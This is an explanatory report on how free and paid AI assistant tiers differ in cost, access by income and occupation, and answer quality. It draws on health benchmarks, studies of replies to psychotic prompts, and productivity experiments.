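Some users worry that AI companies could skew their models towards advertisers. One of them, Sarah Womer, a subscriber who spoke to NPR, uses a search engine without ads when she researches products. Even if ads don't influence the answers, a person who asks which mattress to buy may see an ad for one seller's mattress directly below the answer, while a Plus subscriber will not. The difference is probably small for the tenant's question.

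Ads may also suit chatbots better than agents. Jeff Hancock of Stanford University told NPR that when an assistant works in the background, users have less reason to look at a screen and so less chance to see an ad. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, expects OpenAI always to offer a free ChatGPT but did not promise a free version of its successor, an agent that may be too expensive to give away. If both are right, the free tier could keep up with paid tiers in conversation but fall behind in agents.

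### Each answer costs money

An AI company has to use computing power for every answer, whereas letting one more person read an online article costs a newspaper almost nothing. Turley said that OpenAI introduced subscriptions to keep ChatGPT usable when demand exceeded the company's computing power, and that the revenue was a side effect.

Companies still use price to decide who gets less access when capacity is limited. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro both include priority at busy times. Google has warned that when capacity is tight, it may restrict people without its higher plans first. In May 2026, Anthropic took over the capacity of a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that this would directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers.

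Developer prices give some idea of the amounts involved. For Hydrogen, Google charges developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Carbon started at $2 and $10, with both rates due to double on December 1. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 0.9 cents on Hydrogen. If Carbon uses 20,000 tokens to think and reply to the same question, the cost at the doubled rates is about 40 cents, or 45 times as much, mostly because of the tokens spent on thinking.

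A lower list price does not always mean a lower bill, because the list price is per token and models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A Stanford-led team found in 2026 that the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of comparisons. Suppose Carbon solves a problem with 10,000 output tokens and Hydrogen needs 30,000. Ignoring the small cost of processing the question, Carbon costs 20 cents and Hydrogen 22.5. At Carbon's introductory price, Hydrogen would have cost more once it used over a third more tokens than Carbon.

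Several things can raise the number of tokens a task uses. A model may explore more dead ends before it answers, or a user may set it to a higher level of effort. An agent often rereads its earlier work at each step, so if a weaker model needs more steps, the customer pays for much of the same text more times. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so the same page can take more tokens with one model than with another.

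Subscription allowances have the same problem because they limit computing rather than the number of answers. A subscriber with "five times the usage" may get few extra answers after moving to a stronger model or a higher thinking level. OpenAI, for example, counts the fastest mode of GPT-6 Astra at eight times the standard rate, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* warns that a larger allowance does not guarantee twice as many completed tasks.

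### When it pays to sell a weaker version

Cost explains why companies ration their best models, but not why they sell several versions at such different prices. Customers also differ in how much they will pay, and a company usually cannot tell who would pay more. It can offer a good version at a high price and a weaker one at a low price and let customers choose, which economists call versioning. Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen worked out the theory for a monopolist in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). In their model, the customers who care most about quality get as much of it as they would in an efficient market. Everyone else gets less, because a better cheap version would tempt those customers to switch to it.

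In a hypothetical example, a professional would pay $60 a month for the full model and a casual user would pay much less. The full model costs the company $5 a month per user to run, and the weaker one costs $1. The example has three cases, which differ in how much the customers think each version is worth.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, value to professional | $60 | $60 | $60 |
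| Weaker model, value to professional | $20 | $14 | $32 |
| Full model, value to casual user | $15 | $15 | $40 |
| Weaker model, value to casual user | $10 | $10 | $30 |
| Profit: full model, professional only | $55 | $55 | $55 |
| Profit: full model for both, at one price | $20 | $20 | $70 |
| Profit: one version for each | $54 | $60 | $82 |

In case 1, the company could sell the weaker model to the casual user for $10. But the professional could then buy it too, paying $10 for something worth $20 to them and coming out $10 ahead. To keep the professional on the full model, the company would have to make that choice at least as good by cutting its price from $60 to $50. It would gain $9 on the casual user but lose $10 on the professional, so it sells only the full model, and the casual user gets nothing.

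In Case 2, the only change is that the weaker model is worth just $14 to the professional, perhaps because it can't handle long documents. The company now needs to cut the full model's price by only $4, to $56, so it makes sense to sell both. The casual user gets an assistant because the weaker model was made less useful to the professional, who would never have bought it. The professional also pays less than before, and the company earns more.

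In case 3, the casual user values the full model at $40. If the company had no weaker version, it would sell the full model to both users for $40 a month. Adding a weaker version lets it charge the professional $58 for the full model and sell the casual user the weaker one for $30. The professional then pays $18 more a month, and the casual user gets a worse model than before. So a weaker version helps people when they would otherwise have no model, and harms them when it replaces a better one.

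Selling a weaker version can raise profit even if it costs as much to run as the full model. If both cost $5 to run in case 2, the company would still earn $56 by selling both versions and $55 by selling only the full model. Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee described examples in *Damaged Goods* (1996). IBM sold a cheaper laser printer that was essentially its standard one, slowed from ten pages a minute to five. Intel sold a version of its 486 processor with the part for fast arithmetic disabled. Deneckere and McAfee showed that deliberately damaging a product can leave the seller and every customer better off, as it does in case 2.

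None of this explains a free plan. If the company gave the weaker model away in case 2, it would have to lower the full price to $46 and would make $40 in all, less than the $55 it could make by selling only to the professional. The free version has to bring in something else, such as advertising revenue, future subscribers or users who would otherwise go to a rival. If there were 20 users who would never pay anything for every professional, ads would have to earn a little over $1.70 a month from each of those users. This is probably one reason advertising and free plans with generous limits have arrived together.

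### Do the payers support the free users or cause their limits?

Companies justify tiers by saying that paying users make the free service possible. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that ads help pay for the infrastructure behind the free and low-cost plans. Subscribers also help cover the cost of training a model, which is the same however many people use it. A single price would be either too high for most free users or too low to cover that cost. The change from ten messages every five hours to unlimited text chats fits this account, but it could also be explained more simply by Luna being the cheapest model in its family to run.

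The case against dividing access by price is that it gives a company a reason to keep the free plan worse than it could afford to make it. The French engineer Jules Dupuit noticed the same incentive on the railways in 1849. He argued that railway companies left the roofs off third-class carriages mainly to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third, rather than to save the price of a roof. Similarly, a company selling AI would want its free version to fall noticeably short on the things professionals care about.

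Most differences between AI plans track cost, since stronger models and longer thinking use more computing power, but a few are harder to explain that way. Claude's free users can create only five projects, which are folders for chats and files, and a sixth would presumably cost Anthropic very little. OpenAI's fastest mode comes only with the $500 plan, and at launch subscribers on cheaper plans could not unlock it even by buying credits. Restrictions like these look like versioning. But paid features can also become free. Engadget's *Claude AI* listed the design tool Claude Design as a paid feature in June 2026, and free users had it by late November. Competition also limits how bad a free plan can get, because dissatisfied users can easily switch to another company's assistant. The 1978 theory leaves this out because it assumes a single seller.

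Subscriptions may be a bigger obstacle for poorer users than any deliberate damage. A tenant may need a very good answer only once a year. At Google's list prices, that answer might cost 40 cents with Carbon, but the cheapest plan with Carbon costs $19.99 a month and offers it in Search, while Carbon in the Gemini app costs $99.99. Someone who uses the model every day gets far more for the same fee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested selling AI like electricity, by the amount used. That would suit the tenant better if they could see the price before running the model.

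## Who pays for the better tiers

Most people who use AI assistants don't pay for them. In the United States, people with higher incomes are more likely to pay, but only a small minority of them do. Many other people get a paid plan through their job, so access depends on occupation as well as income.

### How many people pay

In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in 18. It also had more than 9 million paying business users, according to the Chinese news item *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from DoNews. By December, OpenAI counted more than 100 million paying subscribers among 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in 12.

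Counting business users in both totals, the number of people paying for ChatGPT rose about 70% in nine months, from about 59 million in February to 100 million in December. Their share of weekly users rose from 6.6% to 8.3%. The unadjusted totals seem to show a doubling, but only December's includes business plans, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The December total presumably also includes subscribers to the $8 Go plan, who get the same chat model as free users. OpenAI's Nick Turley told Michigan Public that the number of paying users could quadruple from 50 million, but that subscribers would always be a minority.

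Banks can see which of their customers pay for AI services. About 3% of Bank of America's customer households did in early 2026, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). About 60% of those households spent $20 a month or less, and 7% spent more than $100. *Consumer Health Check* (2026), from PNC, another large US bank, reported a share of 2% among PNC's own customer households. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* applied that 2% to all US households, but the data cover only PNC customers. For comparison, a PNC economist told CBS that about 25% of US consumers pay for streaming.

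These figures are probably too low. A bank misses subscriptions that customers pay for with another bank's card, and it may not recognise AI included in a larger package. Neither bank has published a newer share. In September, Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026) reported that the youngest adults' spending on "reading and information" subscriptions had risen by about 60% in a year, but that category also includes newspapers, magazines and audiobooks.

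Polls give higher figures. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults in March for the research group Epoch AI, and about 5% said they paid for Microsoft Copilot, 4% for ChatGPT, 3% for Google Gemini and 1% for Claude. One person can pay for several services, so the share who paid for at least one could be from 5% to about 15%. The Copilot figure includes people who have it as part of Microsoft 365, some of whom may have wanted only Word and Excel.

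People also make mistakes about their subscriptions. The pollsters included an invented service, Clarity AI, to catch careless answers, and 25 respondents reported a paid subscription to it. Only 44 reported one to Claude and 32 to the search assistant Perplexity, so most of the reported subscriptions to smaller services may be mistaken. Among the 165 people with a paid ChatGPT plan, 30% weren't sure which one they had, and 25% chose Pro, the most expensive. Some may have had Pro through work, but others probably confused the names, since Anthropic and Google call their $20 plans "Pro".

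The same poll suggests why so few people pay. On the day they used AI most in the previous week, 62% of users gave it only one or two quick tasks, and just 6% relied on it heavily. About 18% said a service moved them to a weaker or slower version at least once a month. Another 25% didn't know whether this had happened, and people who don't notice a weaker model have less reason to pay for a better one.

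### The income gap

PNC divides its customers into thirds by estimated income. Consumer Edge, which sells consumer spending data, compares US consumer cardholders across several income groups, from under $40,000 to $150,000 and above. The table shows the share who pay in each source's lowest and highest income groups.

| | Lowest group | Highest group | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
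| PNC, January 2025 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| PNC, January 2026 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Consumer Edge, early 2025 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Consumer Edge, early 2026 | 2.4% | 5.0% | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Some of these numbers are calculated from reported figures. Consumer Edge reports that the highest group gained 2.5 points to reach about 5%, so it started at about 2.5%. It also reports that the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 points in early 2025 and 2.6 points a year later. Subtracting those gaps puts the lowest group at about 1.1% and then 2.4%. For PNC, 0.2% is too heavily rounded to give a reliable ratio, so the 5.4 is calculated from the 2026 shares and the bank's growth rates, 173% for the lowest third and 153% for the highest.

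In both data sets, the difference roughly doubled while the ratio fell slightly. Consumer Edge emphasises that more people in every group are paying, while PNC emphasises that the gap continues to widen, and both are right. In January 2026, the top third of PNC's customers made up about 61% of its paying households and the bottom third about 12%.

The two sources differ more on the size of the ratio. Consumer Edge compares more extreme income groups, so its ratio should be larger, but it is less than half of PNC's. This may be because PNC estimates income from deposits into its own accounts. Someone whose salary goes to another bank will look poor in PNC's data, and may also pay for ChatGPT with the other bank's card. Such customers would make the lowest third appear to subscribe less than it does. The true ratio may be closer to Consumer Edge's, although its figures are rounded too.

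Bank of America also found that households with incomes above $125,000 were the most likely to pay. However, median spending among paying households grew more than twice as fast in the $75,000 to $125,000 group.

Money is probably only part of the reason. A $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, or 0.8% of a $30,000 income. That is a real expense for a household with little to spare, but many such households pay for streaming. Bank of America suggests that people in well-paid industries such as finance may also buy AI for themselves because they come across it at work. Age matters too. In PNC's data, 2.5% of households in Generation Z, the youngest adults, pay for AI, about the same as for millennials and Generation X, who are further into their careers. Only 0.5% of baby boomer households pay for it.

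In *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, Axios describes a "staggering class divide" between advanced users of AI and everyone else. The divide in the card data doesn't separate rich from poor very well, because about 95% of Consumer Edge's richest group don't pay either.

So far, this limits how much personal subscriptions can widen the knowledge gap. The invented example in the first section assumed a 30-point difference between two groups in the share who pay, which produced a gap in learning of 1.5 answers per 100 questions. With Consumer Edge's 2.6-point difference and the same assumptions about the models, the gap would be only 0.13 answers per 100.

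If the share of people who pay kept growing at last year's rate in each group, about 40% of the highest group and 25% of the lowest would pay by early 2029, a gap of 15 points. Growth rarely stays that fast for long, but the gap could become several times larger well before most people subscribe.

### Who uses AI at all

People with higher incomes are more likely to pay for AI partly because they are more likely to use it at all. Epoch AI combined three polls from March and April 2026 to compare the household incomes of each service's weekly users. The last column of the table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, divides the share of adults who use the service in households with incomes of $100,000 or more by the share in households with incomes below $50,000.

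| Weekly users of | Household under $50,000 | Household $100,000 or more | Relative likelihood of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6% | 80% | 6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15% | 64% | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 60% | 1.7 |
| Google Gemini | 20% | 56% | 1.4 |
| Grok | 22% | 56% | 1.2 |
| Meta AI | 32% | 37% | 0.5 |
| All US adults | 24% | 50% | |

The richer group, for example, makes up 50% of adults but 60.3% of ChatGPT users, while the poorer group makes up 24% of adults but 17.2% of users. Adults in the richer group are therefore about 1.7 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in the poorer group (60.3/50 divided by 17.2/24). The ratio for Claude is much less certain, because only 201 respondents used it and very few of them were in the poorer group.

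Price can't explain most of these differences, since all six services have free versions. How people come across a service probably matters more. In the March poll, 55% of Meta AI's users had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, which people at every income level have on their phones. Among Copilot's users, 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word or Teams, which many people use at office jobs.

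The share of a group that pays for AI is the share that uses it multiplied by the share of those users who pay. If richer people are 1.7 times as likely to use AI and 2.1 times as likely to pay, as in Consumer Edge's data, then richer users are only about 1.2 times as likely to pay as poorer users. Most of the income gap in paying would then come from the gap in use. With PNC's ratio of 5.0 for paying, richer users would be about three times as likely to pay, and the gap in use would explain a smaller part.

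This calculation is rough because it uses ChatGPT to stand for AI in general and the income groups in the three sources don't match. Consumer Edge compares people further apart in income than Epoch AI does, so the difference in use between its groups is probably larger than 1.7. If so, payment would explain even less. A poll that asked the same people about their income, use and subscriptions could settle this, but it would need a large sample because so few people pay.

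These data show how payment varies by income, not by education. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a US survey organisation, found that use of AI, at least, rises with each level of education. Graduates also tend to earn more, so they are probably more likely to subscribe, but the difference by education could be larger or smaller than the difference by income.

### When an employer pays

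Card data leave out the many plans that employers buy. In the March poll, 10% of adults had a paid version of Copilot through an employer or school, twice as many as paid for it themselves. For ChatGPT, 3% had a plan through an employer or school and 4% paid for their own. Of the people who used AI for work, 44% used a service their employer provided, either alone or alongside a personal one.

Access to the better tiers therefore also depends on occupation. An office worker may have Copilot because the company added it to everyone's Microsoft 365 account, while an electrician with the same income has to buy a plan or use a free one. If well-paid office jobs come with AI more often than other jobs, the card data understate the income gap in access.

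People with paid plans also use AI more for work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) looked at employed people who had used AI in the past week, and reported the share who used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks:

- 38% of those on free plans
- 58% of those who paid for a plan themselves
- 76% of those whose employer provided one

Epoch AI acknowledges that the direction of cause is unclear. An employer may get people to use AI by giving them a good version, or people who already use AI heavily may reach the limits of a free plan and ask their employer for a better one. A company could distinguish between these explanations by giving paid plans to randomly chosen employees first and to the rest some months later.

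Evidence on particular occupations is thin. In July 2026, Epoch AI polled 1,103 employed adults, of whom 469 had used AI for work in the past week. It asked those 469 who paid for the AI they used. The answers came from five occupational groups of 49 to 207 people. In a group of 49, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points at 90% confidence, and weighting widens it. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the group figures as signs of large differences, not as precise levels. It also put the question only to people who already used AI at work, so the poll can't show how many cleaners or drivers have no access through their job.

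Better evidence may come from Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a tracker that began in October 2026 and will repeat its core questions every month. It has one overall question about who pays for AI at work, whereas the July poll had a separate question for each service. The new question is easier to interpret, but the change makes comparing October's answers with July's risky.

An AI plan provided by an employer may add less to a person's general knowledge than one they buy themselves. Corporate accounts often limit personal use, according to Michigan Public, so an employee may not be able to ask the better model about a rash or a lease. But practice at work could still help them get more out of a free assistant at home than someone whose job never involves AI would.

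### The same price in a poorer country

Incomes differ far more between countries than between the American groups above. The table uses example incomes to show what share of a year's income a plan would take at US prices.

| Yearly income | $4.99 a month | $20 a month | $100 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.06% | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| $30,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4% |
| $3,000 | 2% | 8% | 40% |

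A year of the $20-a-month plan would cost someone who earns $3,000 a year about a month's pay. Even Google's $4.99 plan would take a larger share of that person's income than a $100 plan takes from someone who earns $100,000 a year.

Companies can charge less in poorer countries, but the computing power behind an answer costs about the same wherever the user lives. A $20 monthly plan takes 0.8% of a $30,000 annual income, and it would have to cost $2 to take the same share of a $3,000 income. A long answer from Carbon costs about 40 cents at Google's developer prices, so $2 would pay for five. Google's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but a discount that large would probably still require tight usage limits, a weaker model or another source of money, such as advertising.

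## How answers differ between free and paid tiers

A subscription usually buys a stronger model, but that model may answer an ordinary question in much the same way as the free one. Health questions are a good way to compare the tiers because doctors can judge the answers and a bad answer can do harm. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

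### OpenAI's health scores

On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began letting US users give ChatGPT access to their medical records and Apple Health data. Free users had GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health.

The two tiers had seemed nearly equal a month earlier, when OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as the company's frontier Thinking models on its hardest health tests. The gap reopened because paying users got a new model while free users kept the old one.

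OpenAI's main health test is HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. OpenAI also uses a harder selection from HealthBench, a version limited to criteria that several physicians agreed on, and a separate test of clinicians' questions. The scores below, out of 100, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and include GPT-5.6 Luna, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant on the free plan in August.

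| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (free until August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (free from August) | GPT-5.6 Sol (paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Sol scored 15.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on clinicians' questions but only 3.6 points higher on the general test. Luna then cut the gap on the general test to 1.7 points. The general test is probably the better guide for someone who wants to know what a rash might be, and the tiers scored close together on it. Someone who connects years of lab results and asks what has changed may need help closer to a clinician's task, and the paid model was clearly better on clinicians' questions.

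Answer length doesn't explain Sol's lead on clinicians' questions. OpenAI deducts points for longer answers because they have more chances to meet the criteria, but the lead is about the same without the deduction. The version of Sol in use when the health feature opened may have been further ahead. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, an independent leaderboard, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July, though the higher score could come from a longer thinking setting.

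The Decoder's news article *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay* reports much larger gaps, with Sol at 88.0% against 53.2% for completeness and 83.0% against 50.8% for helpfulness with health decisions. It attributes these figures to HealthBench Professional, but the two criteria come from a different exercise, in which a panel of physicians rated answers by models and by other physicians. The lower figures probably belong to the physicians or to the old GPT-4o, since the panel had already rated GPT-5.5 Instant above physicians and older models in June. The article's figures are not evidence of a 35-point gap between free and paid ChatGPT.

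The Decoder also wrote that both models beat doctors on HealthBench Professional. Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. If OpenAI scored the doctors and the models the same way, GPT-5.5 Instant scored below the doctors, Luna was level with them and Sol was well above them. About a third of the test's conversations come from physicians trying to make models fail, so a low score doesn't mean that most everyday answers are wrong.

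Becker's figures also cast some doubt on OpenAI's claim of near-equality in June. The earlier GPT-5.4 had scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional, about ten points more than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI based its claim on an average of several tests, which can hide a weakness on one of them. In ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's workspace for medical professionals, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0. The tools and instructions around a model can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

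### Factual errors

OpenAI also tested how often its models get facts wrong. On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, Luna gave 62% fewer answers containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did, and Sol gave 68% fewer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). On two other sets of questions, one typical of fact-heavy conversations and one from conversations in which users had reported errors, Luna made about 30% fewer errors and Sol about 60% fewer.

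This comparison of Luna with Sol assumes a hypothetical starting rate for GPT-5.5 Instant of 20 answers with errors out of 100. The reductions from that rate are OpenAI's figures.

| Answers with an error, out of 100 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, legal and financial questions | 20 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Other factual questions | 20 | 14 | 8 |

Whatever the starting rate, errors were about 19% more common with Luna than with Sol on the medical, legal and financial questions, and about 75% more common on the other questions. The August update therefore brought free users' error rate close to subscribers' on the questions where errors do the most harm, but left a larger gap on the rest. Real conversations should contain fewer errors than these tests, because OpenAI picked questions that models tend to get wrong. OpenAI also used another AI model with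 web access to find the errors, and it may have missed some.

The models have changed again since. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced GPT-6 Sol for subscribers from October 7 and GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans from October 8. OpenAI's plan pages still listed GPT-5.6 Luna later that month, perhaps because the change was gradual. On November 24, Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reported a newer Sol for everyday chat, so paying users have probably changed models again. Free users had four default models between March and October, so a comparison of tiers can be out of date by the time a journal publishes it.

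OpenAI and its critics describe such changes differently. When Luna became the free default, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* objected that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the model it replaced, and both claims are true.

### Replies to psychotic prompts

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of ChatGPT: the free one, the paid GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 79 messages of the kind a person with psychosis might send. Some expressed paranoia or an exaggerated sense of importance, and others described hallucinations or were disorganised. The researchers also wrote an ordinary message of similar length and style to match each one, then sent all 158 messages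 once to each version.

Clinicians then rated the 474 replies as appropriate, somewhat appropriate or inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced them. They could see whether a message was psychotic, so the blinding reduces bias more in comparisons between versions than between kinds of message.

Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, reports odds ratios of about 26 for the free version and 8 for the paid GPT-5. Each ratio compares psychotic messages with ordinary ones within the same version, though the headline is easy to read as a comparison between the two versions.

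Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, so an odds ratio is different from a ratio of chances. Suppose both versions reply badly to 5 ordinary messages in 100, which is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the free version's odds ratio of 26 gives odds of 1.37, or 58 bad replies per 100 psychotic messages. Multiplying by the paid version's odds ratio of 8 gives 0.42, or 30 per 100. The free version would then reply badly to psychotic messages about twice as often as the paid one.

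Even that depends on both versions handling ordinary messages equally well. If the free version replied badly to 2 ordinary messages in 100 and the paid one to 8, the same odds ratios would produce 35 and 41 bad replies to psychotic messages, and the paid version would be the worse of the two. (The examples simplify the three-point scale to good and bad replies.)

Shen and colleagues compared the versions directly. A news release from JAMA Network, the journal's publisher, says GPT-5 did better than the free product, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, especially in a study like this one, where every version got the same messages. So there is reasonable evidence that the tiers differ, but the size of the difference is much less certain than it seems from the number 26. Shen and colleagues found no difference between GPT-5 and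 GPT-4o, and judged all three versions unacceptable by clinical standards.

Shen and colleagues are also concerned about who uses the free version, because people at risk of psychosis are more often poor. Amandeep Jutla, one of the study's authors, told Dolan that the test may understate the problem, since it used single messages and many reported cases involved very long conversations. However, Shen and colleagues had released a first version of the paper by November 2025, and OpenAI has replaced the free model several times since.

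A newer paid model can do worse on safety tests than an older free one. In August, OpenAI tested its models in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out harmful replies. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users were about to lose. OpenAI had set Sol to its shortest thinking time for this test, and trials with real users showed no increase in harmful replies.

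### Longer and colder answers

A stronger model's writing may also suit patients less well. For *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 answers to health questions from three OpenAI models on March 5, 2026. The questions covered 11 subjects, including diabetes and fitness, and half of them mentioned a social media influencer. Software measured each answer's length, readability, tone and supposed bias.

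| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 227 | 305 | 423 |
| Readability (higher is easier) | 26.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Tone, compared with the average | +0.20 | +0.02 | −0.22 |
| "Length bias", compared with the average | +0.045 | −0.074 | +0.029 |
| "Religion bias", compared with the average | −0.063 | −0.039 | +0.102 |

Scherr concludes that the paid model, GPT-5.2-thinking, gave longer and more readable answers that were also colder and more biased. None of the 1,320 answers reached a readability score of about 60, the minimum that health authorities recommend for patients.

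The bias scores are weak evidence. A small language model estimated how well each answer fitted labels such as gender bias or religion bias, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average answer scored 0.65 for religion bias, which is implausibly high for advice about fitness or diabetes. Scores for the six kinds of bias were also strongly correlated (.86 to .98) among answers on the same subject. Real religion bias and excessive length are unlikely to occur in nearly the same answers, so the model was probably reacting to some general feature of the text.

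The differences between models were also small. Together, the choice of model and the mention of an influencer explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in bias scores within a subject. GPT-4o did worse than the paid model on length bias. Scherr acknowledges that the scores don't confirm actual bias and recommends that people check the answers.

Tone is easier to interpret, but a "cold" answer is only one with fewer positive words or more negative ones. Listing the symptoms that should send a patient to hospital will make an answer colder by this measure, but may also make it better. Scherr also warns that the study had limited power to detect differences in tone and readability.

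GPT-4o represents the free tier poorly. OpenAI had withdrawn it from free users about three weeks before the test, and Scherr also describes GPT-5.2-chat as free. Shen and colleagues counted GPT-4o as a paid version. If GPT-5.2-chat is used as the free model instead, the paid model loses most of its readability advantage. Subscribers got 118 more words per answer, at almost the same reading level and in a colder tone. Mentioning an influencer in the question lowered readability by nearly four points, a larger difference than the paid model made.

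### Do better models lead to better work?

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured the work people produce with AI models, which tests of the models' answers alone do not. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did a task from their own profession, such as revising a financial report. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of 13 AI models of different ages and sizes. Experts graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

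Merali found that each year of model progress cut the time people needed for a task by about 8%, or two minutes out of 25. Merali did not test price tiers, but on this estimate a free user whose model is a year behind would need about 9% longer than a subscriber.

The results for quality were different. Merali compared people's work with what the models produced on their own, on tasks that involved only analysis and writing.

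| Average grade out of 7 | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | about 5 to 6 | about 4.3 |

Access to any model raised people's grades, but access to a better one did not raise them further. People improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. Handing in the strongest models' work unchanged would often have earned them the bonus. Merali's explanation is that people can only improve on work slightly better than their own. They may also have described the task to the model less fully than the researchers did, and so never seen its best answer.

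The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain in quality. With about 500 people in 14 groups, each model had around 36 users, and only some of them did the analysis and writing tasks. Participants also used a plain chat window with few tools, so the results provide little evidence about agents, which can deliver finished work without a person rewriting it.

An earlier translation study, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), had a more encouraging result. It tested 300 professional translators with 13 models that are now long out of date. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, translators worked about 12% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7. Quality may have risen because translators can compare a sentence with the original and leave a good one alone, whereas it takes more judgement to tell whether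 a business report is good.

Merali also reported that weaker translators gained four times as much as stronger ones, measured in time saved rather than quality. "Weaker" meant slower than the median on a first task without AI. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the slower half saved about 90 seconds a task and the faster half about 21. Merali gives these savings as 21.1% and 4.9%, which both appear to be shares of the overall average of about seven minutes a task. The difference was probably smaller as a share of each group's own time, because the slower translators took longer on each task.

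The two experiments partly support Morisco's argument that how people judge answers now matters more than which AI they can use. A better model saved time on the business tasks, but its users turned its better answers into better work only on the translations. The value of a better tier therefore depends on whether its user can recognise a good answer.

### Errors that users can't see

Some differences between free and paid answers are easy to notice. A free user can see that an answer is short or hard to read, and can ask ChatGPT to expand or simplify it. Factual errors are harder to notice, though the user can look up a claim that seems odd. Omissions are even harder to notice because nothing in the answer shows that something is missing.

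When the tenant from the earlier example asks about the deposit, the assistant might give the wrong deadline for a complaint, which the tenant could correct by checking a government website. But if the assistant never mentions a deadline, the tenant has no reason to look for one. OpenAI's physician panel looked for similar omissions in health answers, such as overlooking a warning sign or failing to ask for information that only the patient could provide. Patients often don't know enough to notice these omissions.

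A user with the psychotic delusion that their neighbours are spying on them may find a reply that agrees more helpful than one that suggests seeing a doctor. User ratings would then favour the more dangerous reply, so a company can't rely on satisfaction scores to show whether its free model is good enough.

Merali's participants could have handed in high-grade work but handed in something worse. Similarly, subscribers who can't recognise a better answer may get little from paying for a stronger model.

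Researchers could measure the difference between tiers by asking both the same questions on the same day and showing the answers side by side, without labels. For questions about tenancy, both lawyers and ordinary tenants would pick the better answer in each pair. Pairs on which the lawyers agree but the tenants are split would show how much of the difference people can't see when they choose a plan. The researchers should use the apps rather than the developer versions of the models, because limits and tools also affect what users get. They should also test the free tier with ChatGPT's Think button, since some of the paid model's advantage may disappear when the free one has more time to work.

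## Who learns most when everyone has the same model

If companies gave everyone the same model, people would still differ in schooling, prior knowledge and how they use an assistant. Experiments that give all participants the same tool show roughly how large a gap these differences would leave. In most of them, weaker performers gain more than stronger ones while they have the AI, but they have caught up much less once it is taken away. In a few experiments, stronger performers gain more even while everyone has the AI.

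### One assistant, two education groups

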